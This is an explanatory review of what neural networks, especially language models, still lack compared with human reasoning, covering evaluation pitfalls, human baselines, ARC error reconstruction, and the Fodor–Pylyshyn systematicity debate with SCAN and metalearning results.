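# What Neural Networks Still Lack Compared with Human Reasoning

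## What reviews mean by reasoning and by a gap

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Researchers have compared these networks with human minds since the first ones were built, and have written a great deal about what people can do that networks cannot do, or can do only some of the time. The four abilities they discuss most often are recombining familiar parts in new ways, inferring causes, using common sense, and learning a new rule from a few examples. Most of the recent writing is about language models, which are networks trained to predict text.

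Reasoning means drawing conclusions from what one already knows. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) also includes making decisions, so both a snap judgement about somebody's mood and a proof count as reasoning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition that requires valid conclusions that follow from logical principles. The surveys mostly use the looser definition, which is one reason they list so many failures.

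Logicians distinguish three forms of reasoning. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. If a pharmacy closes at six on weekdays and it is now seven on a Tuesday, the pharmacy is closed. Induction goes from cases to a general rule or a forecast. Someone whose bus has come late every Monday for two months can reasonably expect it to be late next Monday, though a new driver could prove them wrong. Abduction goes from observations to the explanation that would best account for them. If the kitchen smells of smoke, the window is open in January and there is a blackened slice in the bin, the best explanation is that somebody burnt the toast. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Real problems mix the forms, as when a mechanic guesses at a cause from a noise, works out what else would be wrong with the engine, and checks.

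### From predicting text to writing out steps

Nearly all current language models share one network design, the transformer, and developers train them in stages. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe the usual sequence. It begins with pretraining. The developer gathers text on the scale of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model, for each stretch of text, outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Call the tokens u₁, u₂ and so on, let k be the number of earlier tokens the model can look back on, and let Θ stand for its weights. Training adjusts Θ to raise

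Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

the total log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that really did come next. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything.

A pretrained model can continue any text but is a poor assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's preferences between responses. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, many developers add reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model writes several attempts at one problem, and the program scores each attempt +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

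A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by this kind of reward, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first to become widely known, but by 2022 researchers had already found that telling an ordinary model to think step by step improved its arithmetic and logic. This helps partly because a transformer produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. As Millière and Rathkopf explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), theorists have shown that many problems with a long sequence of dependent steps do not fit into one pass. Every token the model writes goes back into its input, so the written steps work as scratch paper. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a chain of thought may be a plausible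 justification composed after the fact rather than a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

Many people now use models inside a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls, keeps its notes and feeds the results back until the task ends. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so anything the system learns is stored in the model's input or the harness's files. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, since developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, which is like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

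### Four different claims

A reviewer who writes that neural networks lack some capacity may mean that the networks cannot do a task at all, do it unreliably, need far more data or effort than a person, or do it by a different process. Reviewers switch between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

Claims that models cannot do something are the easiest to overstate. In the reversal curse, for example, models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail on questions that need "B is A". They can name a celebrity's parent, but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent's name. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that models easily reverse such facts when the facts are in the prompt. The failure is therefore real but limited to recalling what training stored in the weights, and it does not show that models have no grasp of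 symmetric relations.

A failure supports a claim of inability only if it persists after the experimenter has removed everything else that might cause it. Millière and Rathkopf call these other causes auxiliary factors and give an example. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on grammatical agreement across nested clauses, and the people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen reran the comparison with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been tested on.

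It is not always clear whether a difficulty keeps a model from showing a capacity or is part of what the capacity involves. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) and found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet. They took this as a sign that the models had no general skill at analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. People also have to count positions, and they manage it. Anyone who thinks counting is part of solving such a puzzle will side with Lewis and Mitchell, and repeating the experiment will not change that.

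The claim that a model reasons unreliably is weaker than the claim that it cannot reason, and often better supported. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple letter code, it succeeded 51% of the time if the hidden sentence was probable English and 13% if it was improbable, although the decoding procedure was the same. Van Duijn and colleagues report that reasoning models do much better but are still affected by the probability of the answer. Showing unreliability requires many items, several runs of each (the same system can give very different results on the same task), and changes to the wording that preserve the logic. It also requires testing people on the same changes. Unreliability does not show that the capacity is absent. In small networks trained to do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), researchers found a fully general algorithm already in place while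 memorised answers still interfered with it.

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, give the standard example of the claim that neural networks need more data than people: the best language models learn from trillions of words and a child from millions, a ratio of roughly a million to one. Proving the general claim would take a learning curve for each side, with performance plotted against experience, and some agreement on what counts as experience. A child has also spent years seeing and handling things, which no word count includes. A trained model can often learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt. The ratio may therefore hold for acquiring a language but be a poor guide to how much experience a trained model needs for a small new task.

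Effort is easier to measure, and a system allowed too little of it can look incapable. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental network that can repeat its internal computation as many times as the tester chooses. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for mini lamps because something was too big, by naming that thing. After a few rounds it favoured "jars". After more rounds, with the same weights, it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer.

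A score cannot settle claims about process. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that each handle a narrow numerical pattern, where a schoolchild would add column by column and carry. Finding this requires examining the model's internal workings. van Duijn and colleagues separate three levels of evidence: what the model does, what information its internal activity contains, and whether that information causes the answer, which researchers check by altering the activity and watching the output. Causal evidence is the strongest and the scarcest, since it requires access to the weights. Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating every unfamiliar method as a defect. A strange algorithm that works on any pair of numbers counts as competence at addition, while a giant table of memorised sums does not. On that view, which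 seems right, a difference in process is a gap only where it limits what the network can do with new cases.

### What the main reviews list

Four reviews cover most of the subject. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues wrote the oldest in 2017, before large language models existed, and Lake wrote another with Irie in 2024. Song and colleagues survey only failures. Anand and colleagues sort more than 300 papers into nine kinds of reasoning and collect the weaknesses that recur across them.

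| Review | Written | Newest models within reach | What it lists as missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | 2017 | Image classifiers and game-playing networks of about 2015–16 | Intuitive physics, intuitive psychology, causal models of the world, composing known parts, learning to learn |
| Irie and Lake | October 2024, later revised | Large language models of the GPT-4 generation; reasoning models had only just appeared | Systematic generalisation, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, learning from a few examples, multi-step reasoning |
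| Song and colleagues | February 2026 | Early reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini | Embodied, informal and formal reasoning, each with fundamental, domain-specific and robustness failures |
| Anand and colleagues | June 2026 | Models in papers published up to 2025 | Invented reasoning steps, brittle multi-step inference, weak causal grounding, poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of input, unreliable self-checking |

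The gaps that reviews list are not all of one kind. Irie and Lake describe four long-standing weaknesses that they think training can fix. One concerns systematic generalisation, the ability that lets a child who knows "skip" and "jump twice" understand "skip twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks lack this ability. Another is forgetting, in which a network that learns to classify animals and then written characters tends to lose its ability to classify animals. Irie and Lake attribute all four weaknesses to training that neither rewards the missing skill nor gives the network practice at it.

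Song and colleagues instead use a grid of reasoning types and failure types. Embodied reasoning depends on physical interaction with the world, informal reasoning is intuitive judgement, and formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and code. Fundamental failures come from how the models work and appear across fields, domain-specific failures are limited to a particular field, and robustness failures occur when a trivial change, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, alters the model's answer.

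The word "fundamental" overstates the evidence in these reviews. One of their leading examples, the reversal curse, does not affect BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, and it disappears when the facts are in the prompt. Several of the causes they give for other fundamental failures lie in the training data or the human ratings used in tuning, which developers can change without changing the model's design.

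Reviews also lag behind the models. Song and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that even advanced models struggle to infer rules from limited examples. By November, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) described the most capable models as near the ceiling on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require working out a hidden rule from a few examples. Even a careful survey can lag in this way, because it describes in the present tense the results of papers that tested models available a year or two earlier.

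Coverage of different kinds of reasoning is also uneven. In the collection of Anand and colleagues, 27 papers concern mathematical reasoning and 28 concern reinforcement learning, but only 10 concern common sense, and causal inference appears only under other headings. Answers in mathematics are easy to check automatically, which probably explains part of the imbalance. Few reported failures in an area may therefore mean only that few people have looked for them.

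### The human side of the comparison

People do not reason as logic textbooks recommend. A treatment that 90 in 100 patients survive sounds better to them than one that kills 10 in 100, which psychologists call a framing effect. In anchoring, an arbitrary first number pulls later estimates towards it. In a content effect, people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, many will accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the conclusion does not follow.

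Song and colleagues list all three effects among the failures of language models. They are failures of logic, but they are differences from people only if models show them to a greater degree, and judging that requires figures for both. Such figures sometimes exist. For example, the same survey cites work in which earlier information disrupted the recall of later updates far more in models than in people. Even when models and people share a bias, its cause may differ. Models may absorb human biases from text and from the raters who score their answers, but the transformer's left-to-right processing also makes it sensitive to the order of information, whatever its training data contain.

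The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to tests of grammar, where a critic may expect near-perfect accuracy from a network but excuse a person's mistakes as lapses of attention. The comparison must treat such performance errors the same way in networks and people.

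Whether a system shows a gap also depends on which people took the test. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and get the same instructions, answer format and tools. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, set a much higher bar. It recruited 24 researchers with experience in the field of their task, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A system could easily beat the median adult and still lose to the best of several specialists, but headlines about "human level" seldom specify which comparison they use.

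Comparisons favour the machine when the human participants are badly prepared. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to disclose at least how much time participants had and what resources they could use, because poor preparation makes the human baseline artificially low. Online volunteers can also make mistakes that have little to do with reasoning. LeGris and colleagues examined the wrong answers that some 1,700 of them gave to ARC puzzles, and set aside 15.6% of the distinct ones as near-misses, copies of a grid already on the screen, or blanks. Some of these were probably slips of the mouse, but a plain accuracy score would have counted them all as failures to reason.

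### Whether people and models reach answers in the same way

Several studies have compared human and model effort, using a person's response time and the length of a model's chain of thought. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) used dilemmas about moderating online content, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used abduction problems. People and models both take longer on longer questions, and in the abduction study question length correlated with human response time at 0.669. After controlling for length, that study still found a relation between the two measures of effort, which was highly significant for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. Part of its evidence is that the length of the reasoning model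 DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought predicted people's accuracy on a problem better than a second model's answers did.

These correlations show that people and models find many of the same problems hard. They are weak evidence that people and models use the same method, because a problem can be hard to solve by very different methods.

Errors are more informative than correct answers because there are many more ways to be wrong. LeGris and colleagues began with a correct program for each ARC puzzle, written in a small language designed for such grids. For every wrong answer, human or machine, they had a language model propose changes to a few lines of the correct program. They ran each altered program and kept only those whose output matched the wrong answer exactly or to within a cell or two. A surviving program is a guess at the rule the solver was following. The method accounted for 49.1%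 of the human errors that remained after filtering, and for between 51.5% and 62.8% of the errors of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter at three settings of reasoning effort.

The reconstructed mistakes of people and models are broadly similar. Both settled on rules simpler than the true one. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the human error programs were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% when the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers. Both often adopted rules that fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake in both was to tie the answer to the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost object when the rule concerned the rarest one. This mistake made up 45.2% of the human errors that the method reproduced and between 43% and 64% of the models'. The models' errors were simpler at lower effort settings.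 At the low setting, GPT-OSS-120B solved 25.0% of the puzzles and its error programs were 29.3% shorter than the controls; at the high setting, it solved 72.3% and they were 18.6% shorter. The researchers interpret these patterns as satisficing, which means stopping at the first explanation that seems good enough.

People and the models often struggled with different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the success rates of people and of each model correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. The models' programs had extra arithmetic in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people, who more often left out a single drawing step. A classifier could tell human errors from those of the weaker model settings fairly well, but it did not reliably beat chance for the settings that scored above the human average of 59.9% on a single attempt.

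People and models therefore make similar kinds of errors on different problems, which fits a shared tendency to stop searching too early and different ideas about where to search. The method finds a rule that would produce the answer, but it does not show how the solver reached it. Because it can replace lines of a program but never add any, it will tend to miss errors that make the rule more complicated. It leaves about half of the human errors unexplained. It also needs errors to analyze, and the strongest models now make few on these puzzles.

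## Systematicity: the argument and the controlled tests

Critics of neural networks have argued longest about the ability to recombine familiar parts. Writers often use three terms from this argument interchangeably. The example of a child who has learned the commands "skip", "jump" and "jump twice" is enough to show how they differ.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), call a capacity systematic when the ability to understand or produce some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand or produce certain others. That connection is why the child needs no lesson on "skip twice". By contrast, a traveller who learns from a phrase book can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this sort of competence "punctate",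 meaning that it consists of separate items, any of which could be missing.

An expression is compositional when its meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. This requires each word to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. In "jump twice", "jump" contributes the action and "twice" contributes the doubling. If "twice" meant two after "jump" and five after "skip", a child could not work out "skip twice" from commands like "jump twice". Idioms are the usual exception, since the meanings of "kick" and "bucket" don't explain "kick the bucket".

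Productivity is the capacity to understand or produce an unlimited number of sentences. The child can follow "jump twice and skip twice and jump", and the language sets no limit on the length of such commands. Experimenters test productivity with inputs longer or more deeply nested than any in training. Productivity and systematicity can occur separately. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes a hypothetical language with exactly four sentences, in which each of two names can stand on either side of one verb. A speaker who understands all four is systematic, but a language this small leaves no scope for productivity. Conversely, a program might obey "jump" followed by any number of further "jumps" and still fail on "skip twice".

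### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s many psychologists proposed neural networks as models of the mind, a position called connectionism. The older, "classical" view was that thinking operates on structured symbols, much as a computer program does. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view with an argument that has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. The explanation is that mental representations have parts, or constituents, which recur in other representations, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
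3. Networks do not have representations of this kind, unless somebody builds a network to carry out a symbol system.
4. A network that carries out a symbol system is a way of implementing the classical theory and no rival to it.

They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which psychology describes it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody could plausibly deny that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Inference is systematic too. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence with four names, can also infer it from one with three. They also bet, without offering data, that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

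The main objection is that human systematicity is imperfect. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, denied that words keep a constant meaning. He argued that the "coffee" in "can with coffee" is not quite the "coffee" in "tree with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that nobody knows exactly how compositional natural languages are, but they pointed to inferences that need constant meanings. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Other connectionists raised a similar doubt about productivity, using the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which almost nobody can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, since people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. They also noted that people easily follow the long chain of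 dogs, cats and rats in "The House That Jack Built".

That reply is reasonable, but networks must then be allowed the same excuse. The reply also makes systematicity a matter of degree in practice, and later writers have treated it that way. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) cites one scheme with three levels and another with six.

If English sentences can have the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then a grammar that allows "John loves the girl" also allows "the girl loves John". A list of whole sentences would give no reason to expect the second from the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must have parts, or constituents, for the same reason. But a symbol system can have gaps too, because its designer can write a rule that lets only some names come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who side with Fodor and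 Pylyshyn, concede this but answer that the system with gaps needs an extra rule, which somebody would have to justify, while the systematic one does not. So symbols make systematicity the default but don't guarantee it. Smolensky accepted that networks are not systematic by default and designed some with an analogue of constituents, by multiplying a vector for a role with a vector for whatever fills it.

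The sharpest reply was to the premise about networks. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn used as examples, one node stood for "A and B" and others for "A" and for "B". The labels on these nodes are independent of one another, so a network could contain a node for "John loves the girl" and none for the reverse. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that the argument would also rule out networks that can handle compositional meaning. A network can implement a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) with a very long but finite tape, and a Turing machine can handle compositional meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this, but no step in their argument exempted such networks, so the argument had to contain an error. Chalmers located the error in the move from networks with one node per concept to networks with distributed representations, which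 spread each concept over many nodes. In a distributed representation, the pattern for "John" can differ according to whether John is hitting or being hit, which makes structure possible. Chalmers granted that someone still has to get the network to use that structure.

A network might become systematic by learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the objection that networks could simply turn out to be systematic. They replied that it is not enough to stipulate this; one must explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds", and the only mechanism they knew of was classical architecture. This was a strong reply in 1988, but by the same standard, a learning process that reliably produces systematic networks from ordinary components would count against their argument.

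*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building in a language of thought merely implements the classical theory and offers no alternative to it. Chalmers replied that being an implementation would not be a serious objection to connectionism as a theory of mind. The second half of the dilemma also doesn't show that networks lack anything, because a network that implements a symbol system has the capacity in question. The first half can be tested, because, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out, if networks cannot reproduce compositional behaviour, they should do worse than people on tasks that demand it.

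Researchers later offered many networks as counterexamples, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. Part of the problem is that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim concerned representations, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses. Most tests measure behaviour, so passing one is not enough to meet the challenge.

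### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) revived the debate for modern networks with SCAN, a set of commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. The commands draw on 13 words and the outputs on six actions: WALK, RUN, LOOK, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

| Words | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| walk, run, look, jump | Do the action once | "jump" gives JUMP |
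| turn left, turn right | Turn once | "turn left" gives LTURN |
| left, right (after a verb) | Turn once, then act | "jump left" gives LTURN JUMP |
| opposite | Turn twice, then act | "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| around | Turn and act, four times over | "walk around left" gives LTURN WALK, four times |
| twice, thrice | Repeat | "jump thrice" gives JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| and, after | Join two commands; "after" puts the second one first | "run after walk" gives WALK RUN |

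In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" means that the second part comes first. "Walk around left" translates to LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, and "jump opposite left" translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP, so the correct output is the first sequence followed by the second. The grammar generates 20,910 commands, and a learner that has worked out what each word does can carry out all of them, including those it has never seen.

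Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, the standard design for translation at the time. These networks read a command word by word, compress it into a vector and then write out the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, trained each on 100,000 presentations and repeated nearly every run five times. The experiments differed in their split, the rule that decides which commands go into training and which are kept for the test.

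| Split | Training | Test | Best network for that split | Best network overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands, chosen at random | The other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | The 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions | The 3,920 that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| New word, "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
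| New word, "jump" | "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The networks did well on the random split without seeing most of the commands. With 2% of the commands in training, the best overall network got about 54% of the rest right, and with 4% about 93%. But a random split leaves large pieces of each test command in the training data, so a network could do well by joining pieces it had already seen. Even at 2%, every test command without an "and" or "after" also appeared in training, eight times on average.

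The length split tests productivity. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 25 actions (16 for the jumping, nine for the walking), and the network had been trained on both halves in other commands. It still usually failed. The network might simply have been stopping too soon, so Lake and Baroni forced it to produce an answer of the correct length. This raised the accuracy of the best network for this split from 20.8% to 60.2%, but that of the best network overall only from 13.8% to 23.6%. Stopping early therefore explains only part of the failure. Even with this help, the better network's accuracy fell from about 96% on answers of 24 actions to 23% on answers of 48.

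The new-word split tests the "skip twice" case, with "jump" in place of "skip". The command "jump" on its own made up about a tenth of the training presentations, so the network had ample opportunity to learn it. It had also seen "twice", "around" and similar words applied to other verbs thousands of times. Yet it scored 0.08%, so it recombined almost nothing. In a typical run it got two composed commands right, and both began with a plain "jump".

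"Turn left" did so much better because its action, LTURN, occurs throughout the training data as part of "walk left" and similar commands. The network therefore had plenty of evidence about how LTURN combines with other actions, but none about JUMP. Its internal representations fit this account. Lake and Baroni measured how similar the network's vectors for different commands were, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so nothing it had learned about them carried over. Even the network that succeeded on "turn left" made errors that are hard to imagine in a person. For example, it correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

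This test may not be fair. In the training data "jump" always stands alone, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) blames the failure on networks picking up such accidental patterns. A person who reads "jump" already knows that it is a verb. Lake and Baroni accepted that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, so they added some. With eight composed "jump" commands in training, the best network for this split reached 38.3% accuracy on the others; with 16 it reached 77.8%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks learned the pattern only gradually, whereas a learner who had grasped the rule would need one or two examples. No people took the 2017 test; Lake and Baroni only wrote that they suspected humans would have no problem with it.

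Follow-up studies had mixed results. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words the network had seen in many combinations rather than only alone. Recurrent networks generalised more than before but still not systematically. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which process a sentence through sliding windows, did better than recurrent ones but still made errors that followed no rule. The 2019 paper on separating syntax from semantics improved scores substantially by changing the network's design, a step Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted. A standard transformer, trained in the ordinary way, still got 99.27% of the new-word commands wrong.

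### Training a network to compose

That transformer figure comes from Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They kept the standard design but trained it with metalearning, a long series of small learning tasks that makes the network better at learning new ones. This time they also tested people.

The participants, recruited online, learned a miniature language of nonsense words whose meanings were rows of coloured circles. Four words each stood for a colour, so "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three others were functions. "Fep" repeated the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red. "Blicket" put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after it. To interpret "wif blicket dax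 kiki lug", a participant had to work out the left side of "kiki" (green, red, green) and the right side (blue), then put the right side first, giving blue, green, red, green.

Each participant saw 14 worked examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered 10 new queries. Lake and Baroni analysed 25 people, after excluding five who failed attention checks. These participants matched the rules exactly on 80.7% of answers, and on 72.5% of those that needed a longer row of circles than any in the examples. About a quarter of their mistakes came from giving every word one circle, as if none of the words were functions, and some came from keeping the circles in the order of the words where "kiki" required a swap.

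The network, a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights, trained on 100,000 episodes. An episode is one complete miniature language, and Lake and Baroni built each in the same way:

1. A program invents a grammar. It pairs four nonsense words at random with four colours and makes three more words into functions. For each function it decides at random whether the word takes one neighbour or two, whether those neighbours may be whole phrases or only single colour words, and in what order and how often to repeat them, up to eight items.
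2. It uses the grammar to generate 14 study examples, each a string of words with its row of circles, and 10 queries.
3. The network receives the study examples and one query as a single long input and outputs a row of circles. It never sees the grammar.
4. Training compares the output with the target and adjusts the weights.
5. The next episode has a new grammar. "Dax" may now be a function and "fep" a colour.

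Because the words change meaning in every episode, the weights cannot usefully store what "fep" means. Only the task of inferring meanings from the examples and combining them stays the same across episodes, so training improves the network's ability to do that. The weights are fixed during the test, so any learning has to happen as the network processes the study examples.

Lake and Baroni excluded from the training episodes the language that people had learned, along with any grammar that would match it after swapping words and colours. On that language, the best of ten training runs answered every query correctly when the network gave its most probable response. When the researchers instead sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, to mimic variation between people, the network was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on longer outputs. The same transformer, trained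 on the 14 examples in the ordinary way, scored zero in all ten runs.

The closeness of the network's 82.4% to the human 80.7% is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network on the rule-following answer for 80% of queries and a typical human mistake for the other 20%, a ratio they chose to match people's behavior. A better measure is how well the network predicted the answers people gave to each query, scored by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. The network scored −358.1, a version trained only on correct answers scored −496.9, and the ordinary transformer scored −1,264.7. But a hand-written symbolic program that knew the true grammar and made the same kinds of mistake scored −357.2, so these scores are no reason to prefer the network to a symbolic model on this task. The network did better than the program on a second task, in which 29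 other people guessed the meanings of made-up phrases without any examples, with a score of −693.1 against −1,008.5.

Lake and Baroni then returned to SCAN. They shuffled the meanings of the action words from episode to episode, so that "jump" might mean LOOK in one and WALK in the next, but kept the meanings of words such as "twice" fixed. Errors on the new-word split fell from 99.27% to 0.22%, and errors on two splits that test new combinations of familiar words fell to 0.06% or less. On the length split, the network got every command wrong. The shuffling also put "jump" into composed commands during training, which the original new-word split excludes, so the word was no longer new to those positions at test time.

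### Objections to the 2023 result, and replies

Critics have objected that the training resembles the test too closely. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. If one ignores which word has which meaning, 179 of them use a combination of functions that also occurs in the 100,000 training episodes. A model could therefore score well on those 179 by remembering familiar combinations and looking up the labels. This finding does not apply to the language that people were tested on, which Lake and Baroni had excluded from training under any relabelling, but that is only one grammar.

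Irie and Lake argue that training for the target skill is the whole idea, and a later section covers the general case for it. On systematicity, Lake and Baroni argue that people practise too. Children get better at learning and combining words between infancy and preschool, and becoming systematic in arithmetic or logic takes years of schooling. Lake and Baroni do not claim that children practise on 100,000 artificial grammars. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* adds evidence from a different task. After metalearning, a network handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples. Like people, it also did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

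The more damaging objection is that the trained network is not very systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the variant that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic, using the same test language and study examples but 100 new queries. They ran each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

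One failure they examined closely has the form "A surround B after B thrice", where A and B are colours, "surround" works like "blicket", "after" like "kiki" and "thrice" like "fep". The answer is B B B A B A. The network had succeeded on the same form with B in all three places, but with A in the first place it gave the correct answer in only 1,993 of 4,320 trials, or 46%. Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause, and shuffling them raised accuracy to 64%. Some of the remaining errors are defensible, since the phrase can also mean A around the whole of "B after B thrice" or something close to it. Counting that reading as correct raises the two scores to 70% and 86%. Accuracy also depended on the colour of B, which was arbitrary. In the fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when B was green and 16% when it was yellow. This is hard to reconcile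 with a rule that applies to any colour, and it resembles understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Ann".

Woydt and colleagues found similarly erratic behaviour when they ran Lake and Baroni's model ten times on each query in the validation episodes. In the worst episode, the model was right 41% of the time. It kept giving three circles for a word that meant "twice", although one of the study examples ruled this out. Woydt and colleagues accept some errors as systematic, such as consistently grouping an ambiguous phrase in the unintended way, but they object to a network that groups it one way for some colours and another way for others.

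Lake and Baroni could reply that people are erratic too, as their 80.7% accuracy shows. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not show the network's pattern, and they are probably right about the colour effect. But none of these studies gave people the 100 new queries, so the suspicion is untested, as Lake and Baroni's was about SCAN in 2017 before they measured it. The result shows that the network has gaps in its competence. Those gaps may well be larger than people's, but this is still a guess.

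There is less dispute about longer answers and new kinds of structure. Lake and Baroni report 100% errors on the SCAN length split and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark that asks for the logical form of English sentences. They conclude that metalearning works for a standard network only when new episodes resemble the training episodes. Goodale and Mascarenhas found failures even on functions close to those used in training, which had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for "repeat five times", with accuracy dropping as the number rose, but not for "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", which leaves the circle unchanged. It could not even copy a study example that contained a word for either of those two functions. When they trained new networks without any functions of length four, those networks could not reliably learn "repeat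 four times", though they had practised three and five. A limit on length alone would not explain this failure, which suggests that the network had to practise each number of repetitions separately.

Lake and Baroni reply that the network scored 77.8% on answers longer than those in the study examples, and they take this as a sign that the right training episodes could promote productivity. The point is fair but limited, because those answers were still within the range of lengths the network had seen in training.

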